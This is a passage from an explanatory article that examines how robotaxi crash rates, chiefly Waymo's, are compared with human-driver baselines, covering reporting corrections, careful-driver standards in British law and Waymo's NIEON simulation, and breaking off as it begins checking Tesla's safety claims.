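The baseline also depends on the city. On freeways in 2023, Atlanta had 14 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles and Phoenix had 5. An automated fleet with a rate of 14 would match human drivers in Atlanta but have nearly three times the rate of those in Phoenix.

Crash rates also vary within a city. To allow for this, Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there:

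baseline = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *w* is the share of Waymo's miles in a cell and *r* is the human crash rate in it. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, the ordinary baseline is 3. For a robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the weighted baseline is 5.

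Ride-hailing trips cluster in dense areas, and the human baseline can be weighted to match. In release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) reports that this weighting raised the human injury baseline from 2.97 to 3.84 crashed vehicles per million miles, using data to July 2024. The weighting is fair in principle because the company's cars drive on those streets, but it makes the result depend on mileage estimates for very small areas.

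Human ride-hail drivers are a natural reference population for robotaxis because they do the same work. *Groundbreaking New Approach to Generating Human Driver Benchmarks* (UMTRI, 2023) describes a study by the University of Michigan's transportation institute that recorded 5.6 million miles of their driving in San Francisco. But the study lacked enough detail about damage and injuries to match its crashes with those that robotaxi companies report.

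### Allowing for unreported crashes

Companies with driverless cars have to report crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not report. Researchers can correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count or removing minor crashes from the AI's count.

For injury crashes, Waymo adds to the human side. If a share *u* of crashes goes unreported, the corrected rate is

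reported rate / (1 − *u*)

With *u*, the share of injury crashes that go unreported, at 32%, the researchers divide the reported crash rate by 0.68, which raises the baseline by 47%. But 32% is a national estimate and may not fit a particular city. A San Francisco health department study, which Scanlon and colleagues cite, compared hospital and police records for severe injuries and found that the police reports were missing 39% of injured vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians. If half of all injury crashes in a city went unreported, the right correction would double the baseline.

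IIHS instead removed crashes from the AI's crash count. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

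The three researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no costly sensors or company name on it. They always counted a crash as police-reportable if an airbag deployed. A complaint of pain usually did not make a crash reportable if the person then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they reached a decision.

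Of the 736 incidents, 80 were judged police-reportable and 79 possibly so, and both groups were counted. The other 577 (78%) were excluded as too minor. Before June 2025, the regulator required reports of any property damage, however small, so the files included many gentle bumps. The automated vehicle was standing still in 429 of the 736 incidents, and only 14% of those were reportable. Of the 159 incidents counted, 89 involved Waymo, and 64 of those happened with no human driver in the car.

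The result depends heavily on this judgement. The next table uses the study's counts for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, and its human baseline of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo incidents included | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable or possibly so | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
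| Definitely police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is unfair because it compares scraped bumpers with crashes that people reported to the police. Choosing between the other two rows is a matter of judgement, and Teoh and colleagues chose the more cautious one.

The researchers also checked their decisions against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the incidents they called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the other 577. They concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. But 16% of 577 is about 92 incidents, and adding the other two groups brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. Some officers may have come only because the car had no driver. If the study undercounted Waymo's crashes in the same proportion, the rate ratio would rise from 0.32 to about 0.36, still a large reduction.

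### Calculating the ratio and its interval

Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles divided by the human 4.06 gives a rate ratio of 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes. The human figure rests on more than 900,000 crashed vehicles, so nearly all the chance error comes from Waymo's 64. A good approximation is to divide and multiply the ratio by

exp(1.96 / √64) = 1.28

With the unrounded ratio of 0.316, this gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, the same as in the study. The interval covers only chance variation, not the added uncertainty about which crashes to include.

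The same formula gives these intervals for each city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.64 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 | 0.26 to 4.1 |

Austin's two crashes are too few to support a conclusion. The overall figure also weights the cities differently for humans and Waymo, since Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives a baseline of 3.84 and a ratio of 0.33, so the mix of cities makes little difference here.

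San Francisco's small reduction, 35%, probably reflects gaps in the crash records more than how the cars drive. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain it. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area but only 29% in Phoenix, as we would expect if California's database leaves out many minor crashes. Those omissions would lower the recorded human crash rate and make Waymo's reduction look smaller than it is. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 75% lower than people's, although it had only five such crashes.

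Across all four cities, Waymo had 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. That is 81% lower, with an interval of 68% to 89%. Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown level of injury. If all seven had hurt someone, the reduction would be 72%.

### Waymo's own results

Waymo's comparison covers five times as many miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports these rates per million miles, all on surface streets:

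| Outcome | Waymo | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing only for chance variation, the reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures imply about three, compared with an expected 58.

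The injury baseline is corrected for unreported crashes and weighted by location, but Waymo's cars were in far fewer injury crashes even without these adjustments. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers the baseline from 3.77 to 2.56 and Waymo's reduction to 74%. If weighting still raises the baseline by 29%, as it did in 2024, removing that too lowers the baseline to 1.99 and the reduction to 66%.

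IIHS built its human baseline independently, but it too relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so agreement between the two studies can't show whether Waymo left anything out. The regulator can investigate missing reports. In 2024 it announced a settlement with Cruise, another robotaxi company, which had failed to fully report a crash with a pedestrian.

### Why the San Francisco baselines disagree

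The two human injury baselines should be similar once both allow for unreported crashes. They match in Phoenix, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the other.

| | IIHS baseline | IIHS baseline ÷ 0.68 | Waymo's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Neither organisation reconciles these figures, so any explanation is an inference. The years covered can explain only a little of the difference. In the IIHS data, the San Francisco area had 1.39 injury crashes per million miles in both 2022 and 2023, then 1.09 in 2024. The rate fell because estimated miles rose 29% while the number of injury crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the rise in miles reflects an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. Using 1.39 instead of 1.27 raises the corrected baseline only from 1.87 to 2.04.

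Weighting human crash rates by where the cars drive explains more of the difference. Waymo's *Dynamic Benchmarks* reports that this weighting raised the San Francisco rates by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. But even a 47% increase would raise 2.04 only to about 3.0, less than half of 6.71.

The remaining gap is most likely due to the different areas covered. IIHS used the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars at the time mostly drove in San Francisco itself. This would account for the gap if people were in injury crashes about 2.2 times as often per mile in the city as in the wider area. That is plausible for a dense city, but neither study demonstrates it.

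The boundary may also have moved, since Waymo merged its Bay Area service areas in 2026. If its baseline now starts from a larger region, the result depends more on weighting towards the crowded centre and less on where the boundary is drawn. Waymo's baseline for serious injuries in San Francisco has fallen from 0.44 in an earlier release to 0.39, which would fit a wider area, though newer crash data could have the same effect.

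San Francisco's baseline for airbag crashes is only 1.5 times Phoenix's, while its baselines for any injury and for serious injury are 3.4 and 3.9 times Phoenix's. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists could account for much of this difference, since they often injure someone without setting off an airbag. San Francisco police may also be more likely to record an injury.

The close match in Phoenix is partly coincidence, because Waymo's baseline is weighted and the IIHS figure is not. Weighting raised the human rates there by 12% to 20%. Without it, Waymo's Phoenix baseline would be about 1.63 to 1.74, which is 11% to 17% below the corrected IIHS figure.

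Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own baseline and 64% below the corrected IIHS one. Residents can be confident that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but less confident about how many fewer. An outside researcher could settle much of the disagreement by adding up the human crashes and miles that Waymo publishes for each cell, first within the city and then across the wider region. This would show how much the choice of boundary changes the baseline.

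### The mix of crashes, towed cars and empty cars

Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types between automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers. The study used 828 ADS incidents from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of human crashes. A language model sorted the companies' written descriptions by crash type.

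The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers in general, the two numbers are equal, because every rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit.

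These shares can't show that driverless cars are safer, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every other type as human drivers would also have a small share of single-vehicle crashes. But IIHS found the same pattern in crash rates. Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower. Waymo's cars were still rear-ended 60% as often as human-driven ones, though the uncertainty interval for that result just includes no difference.

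The language model's crash-type labels matched the companies' coded records in 74% of the cases Jang could check. The model tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting those errors would strengthen the single-vehicle finding. Jang could not directly check the labels for turning crashes against the records. The model's labels also tended to follow the companies' accounts. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model labeled only seven that way, so Jang used the damage records for the rear-end comparison.

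Towing was a poor measure of how serious a crash was. The files contain 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 for the other party's vehicle. Companies tow cars that can no longer drive themselves, even if the only damage is to a sensor. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes looked 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as serious.

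Empty cars make injury rates harder to compare, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In this comparison, people were hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The rate was 44% for driverless crashes with passengers aboard, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

We can use those shares to roughly correct the IIHS result. If every Waymo car had carried someone, and injuries had risen in line with Jang's figures, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 0.44 instead of 0.28, or 71% below the human rate instead of the published 81%. Occupied cars may drive on different roads and at different times, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

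Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. Unlike a taxi, a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has no driver who could be hurt in a crash. This benefits a city, but it doesn't show that the AI drives better. Airbag deployments are a better test of driving because the bags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo points out that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

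### Deaths, freeways, night driving and other companies

Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would have been involved in about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Human drivers would be involved in about six over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small.

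Demonstrating a reduction in fatal crashes would take even longer on freeways, where these crashes are rarer. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that a fleet would need to drive 0.7 to 1.9 billion freeway miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 75% reduction, and 8.4 to 21.4 billion to have the same chance of detecting a 25% reduction.

A good record on minor crashes can't show that an AI driver prevents deaths, because fatal crashes involve a different mix of crash types. On freeways, rear-end crashes make up 45% to 53% of police-reported crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones. Pedestrians are involved in 9% to 21% of the fatal crashes. Waymo's very low rate of serious injuries is stronger evidence that it prevents deaths, but that rate is still based on few crashes.

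Neither comparison covers freeways, where human drivers are much safer per mile than on city streets. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, so if Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than people do, the human crash rate in both comparisons is too low. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of people's, but these figures can't show whether Waymo drives more at night because neither group's miles are broken down by hour.

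Waymo's results also can't be applied to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Cruise had 38 police-reportable driverless crashes in 2023, compared with Waymo's 16. Cruise's rate would be 7.6 per million miles, nearly twice the human baseline, if it drove 5 million miles that year, but only 1.9, less than half the baseline, if it drove 20 million.

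Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) argues that the data show no citywide benefit, and that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, even after a software update. The school bus violations are a fair objection to relying only on crash rates, which miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

The lack of a citywide benefit is weaker evidence. In 2024, Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, while people drove about 10.5 billion on surface streets in the surrounding area. Even if Waymo's cars had never crashed, and every mile had replaced one that a person would have driven, the area's crashes would have fallen by only about 0.13%, which is too small a change for any city to detect.

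Robotaxis could also add traffic, by driving around empty or by attracting people who would otherwise have walked. Whether they still reduce the total number of crashes depends on the share of their miles that replaces human driving. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, that share must be at least 18%. With the IIHS ratio for all police-reportable crashes, it must be at least 32%. A city could estimate this share by asking a sample of passengers how they would otherwise have travelled, and counting the miles the cars drive empty. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes, but that doesn't follow from its crash rates.

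## Choosing between the average driver and an alert, careful one

Waymo and IIHS use crash rates for the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or reading their phones, so a driverless car could crash less often than average and still drive worse than a sober person who watches the road. Teoh and colleagues accept two baselines as legitimate, how people actually drive and how well a person could drive, but so far only the first has a crash rate.

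### Why careful drivers have no crash rate of their own

To calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, you need to know how many times they crash and how many miles they drive. Police often note whether a driver who crashed had been drinking, but nobody records how far drunk drivers travel without crashing. Waymo gives this lack of mileage data as a reason for comparing its cars with all drivers, and adds that nobody is attentive all the time. Someone may drive carefully for an hour and then look at a phone for five seconds, so one trip can include both careful and inattentive driving. Surveys would probably miss many drowsy miles, since tired people often don't notice how impaired they are.

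In 2021 Noah Goodall proposed using video of drivers, recorded in volunteers' cars, to estimate the crash rate of "model driving", which is free of risky behaviour. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues warn in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that removing one bad habit doesn't produce a model driver. They cite a study in which drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. This is a good objection to forecasts of what a phone ban would achieve, but researchers could still measure the crash rate of drivers while they are doing nothing risky.

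The bigger obstacle is the amount of driving they would have to record. At the human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, 5 million miles of recordings would contain about seven injury crashes, and some of those drivers would have been distracted.

### Taking impaired drivers out of the average

Without a measured rate for careful drivers, we can still test how much the choice of baseline might matter. Suppose impaired and inattentive drivers account for a share *f* of human crashes and a share *m* of human miles. The crash rate of everyone else is then

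average rate × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *m*)

and the AI's rate ratio becomes

published ratio × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *f*)

For a given *f*, the AI looks worst when *m* is close to zero, meaning that the excluded drivers have many crashes in very few miles. Waymo's ratio for injury crashes is 0.67 / 3.77, or 0.18. If excluding these drivers removed half of human injury crashes but almost no miles, the ratio would double to 0.36, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 64%. If it also removed 20% of the miles, the ratio would be 0.28.

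The next table assumes that no miles disappear.

| Comparison | Published ratio | With 25% of human crashes removed | With 50% removed | Share that would erase the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures, serious injury or death | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Waymo's figures, any injury | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 82% |
| Waymo's figures, any injury, Los Angeles only | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 65% |
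| IIHS, police-reportable crashes, four cities | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 68% |
| IIHS, injury crashes, San Francisco | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 76% |
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes, San Francisco | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 35% |

The last row is the weakest result for Waymo. Removing 35% of the human crashes would lower the human rate from 2.40 to Waymo's 1.56 per million miles. The 95% interval for the ratio reaches 0.96, and at that value removing only 4% would be enough. But California's records probably leave out many minor crashes, so the human rate may already be too low. Injury crashes are a better guide, though Waymo had only five in San Francisco. The interval for that ratio reaches about 0.59, and even at that value, matching Waymo's rate would require removing 41% of the human injury crashes.

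An older IIHS analysis of the driver errors behind more than 5,000 police-reported crashes gives a rough idea of how many crashes to remove. According to Claims Journal (2020), traffic experts blame human error for about nine crashes in ten, but driverless cars might make many of the same errors. Automotive Fleet reported that such cars might prevent about a third of crashes. Removing a third of human crashes would raise Waymo's overall injury ratio to 0.27 and the San Francisco ratio for police-reportable crashes to about 0.98. A third is only a loose guide, since careful drivers also sometimes fail to see a hazard.

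Removing half of all crashes is also a harsher test than it looks. It removes the crashes of sober people hit by impaired drivers, while the AI's record still includes the times an impaired driver hit it. A fair comparison would put the careful person in the same traffic as the AI. Suppose every crash involves two cars, and half of the crashes involve one impaired driver. Impaired people would then be driving a quarter of the crashed cars, so the baseline should fall by 25%, and Waymo's ratio would be 0.24.

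Waymo's results for different types of crash also support the claim that its cars are safer than careful drivers. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for average drivers, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. For careful drivers to match Waymo at intersections, impaired or inattentive people would have to account for about 96% of the human crashes there. Waymo's advantage was smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, but careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind while stopped.

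### The baseline in British and international law

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, consulted on three possible standards for self-driving vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

The alert, careful driver is a capable-human baseline, and the average driver is the status quo. In a hypothetical example, average drivers are in four crashes per million miles and cause two of them, careful drivers are in 2.5 and cause 0.5, and drivers who never cause a crash are in two. An AI that is in three crashes per million miles does better than the average driver but worse than the careful one. An AI that is in 2.2 does better than both, but worse than a driver who never causes a crash.

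The second standard is hard to apply because it doesn't specify a distance. An American who drives 12,000 miles a year is in a police-reported crash about once in 25 years, so most people cause no crashes in any given year. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could be far safer than those people and still cause a few crashes.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended in their January 2022 report that ministers set the standard. The government of the time proposed a "competent and careful" standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

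The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims, that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers and that road safety improve overall. The phrase "careful and competent" was already familiar in traffic law. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes it as the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely.

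In June 2026 the government opened a consultation on the principles that ministers will use to authorise vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that vehicles must at least match careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher standard. This was still a proposal when professional and industry bodies published their responses in August and September.

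A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same phrase, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Countries had not yet adopted it when the British consultation opened, and the department expected it to come into force in early 2027 if they did.

The department cites Waymo's reductions in crashes and insurance claims as evidence that automated vehicles can improve safety. It says these results suggest that current vehicles do better than the average driver, and notes that they come from one company outside Britain. The results don't directly test the department's chosen standard, because the human drivers in Waymo's crash comparison include careless ones.

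Meeting the first aim of the Act also doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose careful drivers have two crashes per million miles and average drivers have three. An AI that matches the careful drivers prevents one crash for every million miles of average driving it replaces. If it replaces carefully driven taxis, it prevents none, and if its passengers would otherwise have taken a train, it adds two crashes per million miles.

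### Arguments for and against a stricter standard

Several groups wanted more than equivalence with human drivers. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transport, argued that self-driving vehicles should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries. It also wanted the government to assess the vehicles' effect on the whole transport network, since they could add traffic and draw people away from buses, cycling and walking. Some respondents to an earlier government call for evidence thought careful and competent driving was an unambitious standard for machines with better sensors. Streetsblog USA objected on similar grounds to the weaker American comparison with average drivers.

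Public opinion is less clear. A report by DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent driving could greatly increase support for automated vehicles. But people in six government workshops moderately supported the proposed "careful and competent" standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

Industry respondents objected that a higher standard would be unrealistic, impossible to measure and inconsistent with the emerging international rules. The department adds that extra requirements would delay the vehicles and any safety benefit they might bring. One respondent thought that very cautious automated cars might provoke people to drive more aggressively around them.

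The complaint about measurement also applies to the proposed standard. The call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and people listed many of the same behaviours for a higher standard as for the lower one. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the government's draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements, which would help whichever standard ministers choose.

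Delay is the stronger objection. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which modelled the choice between releasing cars that are slightly safer than people and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, releasing the slightly safer cars early prevented more harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state highway safety offices, makes a related complaint in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

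The case for an early release depends partly on whether companies keep improving cars that are already on the road. If they do, a moderate standard has little downside and saves people in the meantime. A stricter standard could save more people in the long run if companies stop improving their cars once they have met the minimum. A regulator could get much of both benefits by announcing in advance when the standard will rise.

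### Testing behaviour instead of counting crashes

The department considered a numerical target, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the safest few percent of them. It rejected this for now because British trials are too small. If careful drivers had one injury crash per million miles and an automated fleet had half that rate, the fleet would need to drive more than 20 million miles to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference. Ministers also have to decide whether to allow the vehicles on the road before their crash statistics are available. And some police forces have had problems with their collision data, which makes local comparisons unreliable.

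The draft principles therefore describe behaviour that testers can check in advance. A vehicle should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and interact safely with other people. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the framework that human examiners use. The agencies intend to try it first on commercial pilot schemes.

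The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific human baseline for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This is more practical than the British wording because researchers could recruit people who qualify, test them in the same situations as the vehicle and publish their scores. But people who know an examiner is watching will probably concentrate harder than on an ordinary journey. Their scores would suit a capable-human baseline but would be too high for a claim about current drivers.

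The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible but needs checking. A person who drives well for an hour has shown general skills that will probably carry over to an unfamiliar junction, but an AI that drives just as well for an hour could still respond badly to something that would not confuse a person, such as an oddly painted lorry. The Act requires ministers to monitor the vehicles' safety every year, which could reveal such failures once enough vehicles are in use.

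Crash statistics also remain part of the draft. When someone supports a safety claim with data on human drivers, the tenth principle requires those drivers to be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A company that compared its cars with all British drivers would not meet this requirement, and one that tried to meet it would face the problem of counting the miles that people drive carefully.

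### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo makes up for the missing data by simulating a careful driver with a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Engineers place the model and Waymo's software in the same simulated emergency, such as a car running a red light, and compare the outcomes.

The model first needs a response time. A stopwatch is hard to apply because, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, real traffic often has no clear moment at which a hazard begins. Waymo's researchers start the clock when another road user first does something surprising. They then measure the ramp-up time, which is how long the evidence takes to show that the driver must act. They fitted a straight line to recordings of people who had their eyes on the road:

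response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

A driver reacts sooner when the car in front brakes hard than when it drifts slowly out of its lane, because evidence of a hazard builds faster. Letting reaction time vary in this way is more realistic than giving every driver the same reaction time, as UN rules on automated lane keeping do.

Waymo can make the model stricter by lowering *a*. At 30 mph, lowering *a* by 0.2 seconds starts the braking 2.7 metres earlier, which can be enough to avoid hitting a pedestrian. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo uses a stricter value for emergencies with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles.

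The simulation then has the model try to avoid the crash by braking alone, swerving left or swerving right, and keeps whichever works best. A real person has to choose one without knowing the outcome, and nobody keeps their eyes on the road all the time, so no actual driver performs like the model. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes the benchmark as better than a typical driver.

Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They reconstructed the crashes and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software ended up in 16 emergencies it might have been able to escape.

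| | Waymo's software | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes could easily be chance. The injury result is more persuasive because Waymo's software left 7% of the risk, compared with 16% for the model, and the researchers report that it did better in every case. The model's score also suggests that impairment and inattention matter a lot, since an attentive driver would have avoided most of the risk in crashes that had killed people.

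Kusano and colleagues describe a much larger test, which Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It contained more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. The software passed by matching or beating the model on both collisions and serious injuries within each of 35 groups of similar scenarios. It didn't have to do so in every scenario. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result can't be converted into crashes per mile.

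The model's main weakness is that it takes over only once an emergency has begun, starting from the speed and position of Waymo's car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. A person who takes one second to react and then brakes firmly needs about 20 metres to stop from 25 mph and 33 metres from 35 mph. A careful driver doing 25 would stop in time, but if the software was doing 35, both it and the model would hit the pedestrian and score the same. The test therefore measures how well the software responds to emergencies but not how well it prevents them, and prevention is a large part of careful driving.

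Because of this inheritance, changing the software can also change the baseline. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of the software braked earlier and harder than the old one but had more simulated collisions. The comparison with the model barely changed, partly because the earlier braking also changed the time at which the model began to react.

Waymo built the model, chose how strict to make it, selected the scenarios and ran the simulations. Some of its choices favour the model over its own cars, such as giving the model the best of three manoeuvres. Waymo also checked its scenarios against 419 simulated collisions that followed incidents in road testing, and added scenarios for the 106 it had not covered. But a company that chooses its own baseline can choose one it expects to beat. An outside body could reduce that risk by fixing the model's settings before each test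 and giving the model a careful driver's speed instead of the software's. It could also test attentive people in some of the same emergencies in a driving simulator, to see whether they do as well as the model predicts.

### Newer cars and ride-hailing drivers

Two other baselines are stricter or more specific than the average driver and use real people. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims that other people made against its cars with claims against human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles. The published reductions imply the following approximate numbers for human drivers over the same distance:

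| | Waymo's claims | Expected for all cars | Expected for newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 75 (88% lower) | 64 (86% lower) |
| Injury | 2 | 25 (92% lower) | 20 (90% lower) |

The newer cars were from model years 2018 to 2021, and many have aids such as automatic emergency braking. People driving them had about 15% to 20% fewer insurance claims than drivers in general, yet Waymo's reductions shrank by only two percentage points. The injury result is based on two claims, so the reduction compared with newer cars could be from about 64% to 99%.

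Comparing Waymo with people driving new cars removes some of the advantage Waymo gets from its modern vehicles, which makes it a better test of the driving itself. This baseline still includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't represent careful ones. Liability claims come closer than crash counts to measuring fault, since a driver hit from behind at a red light will usually file a claim against the other driver.

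Human ride-hailing drivers are the other alternative. Teoh and colleagues consider several studies consistent with their own results, including a 2023 University of Michigan study by Flannagan and others of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Jang also mentions a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover, who compared Uber drivers in the city with driverless Waymo and Cruise cars and with automated cars that had a human supervisor.

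People who drive for a living could have a higher or lower crash rate than the average driver, so they may not be a stricter baseline. They could lose their income if they drove drunk, but they may also work long hours and keep checking an app for the next passenger. Waymo says it can't compare its cars with these drivers across a wide range of crash severities because no public source has both the crashes and the miles. Ride-hailing companies could fill much of the gap by publishing how far their drivers travel in each city and how many crashes they have at each level of severity.

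## Checking whether a published baseline is too low or too high

Most people judging a claim about AI can't rerun the test, but they can often redo the comparison from published figures. Tesla is a good example because people have misread its numbers in both directions. Its executives have said that its driver-assistance software is ten times safer than a human driver, while critics have reported that its robotaxis crash nine times as often as people. Both multiples shrink a great deal when the human data are chosen to match the AI's.

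### Six steps for checking a claim

1. Restate the claim in full. Fill in which people it concerns, their state, their tools, the outcome and the cases.
2. Find the human data. Trace the human figure back to whoever collected it, and read how they defined an error or a crash.
3. List every mismatch between the human data and the AI's.
4. Mark whether each mismatch makes the baseline too low or too high. With crashes, the baseline is too low when the human crash rate is too high.
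5. Recompute the result under rival baselines, first changing one thing at a time and then several together.
6. Report the range of results, along with any mismatches that you couldn't correct.

The fourth step is useful even when nobody can measure how large a mismatch is. If all the uncorrected mismatches favor the AI, its true advantage is probably smaller than the recomputed figure. If some favor the AI and others favor people, the true advantage could be larger or smaller.

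### Tesla's claim to be ten times safer

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer described a car using it as "10x safer". A Reuters investigation, carried by Carrier Management (2026), traced the figure to a claim that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot, a simpler system for highways, travelled ten times as far between crashes in which an airbag deployed as the average US vehicle travelled between crashes that needed a tow truck.

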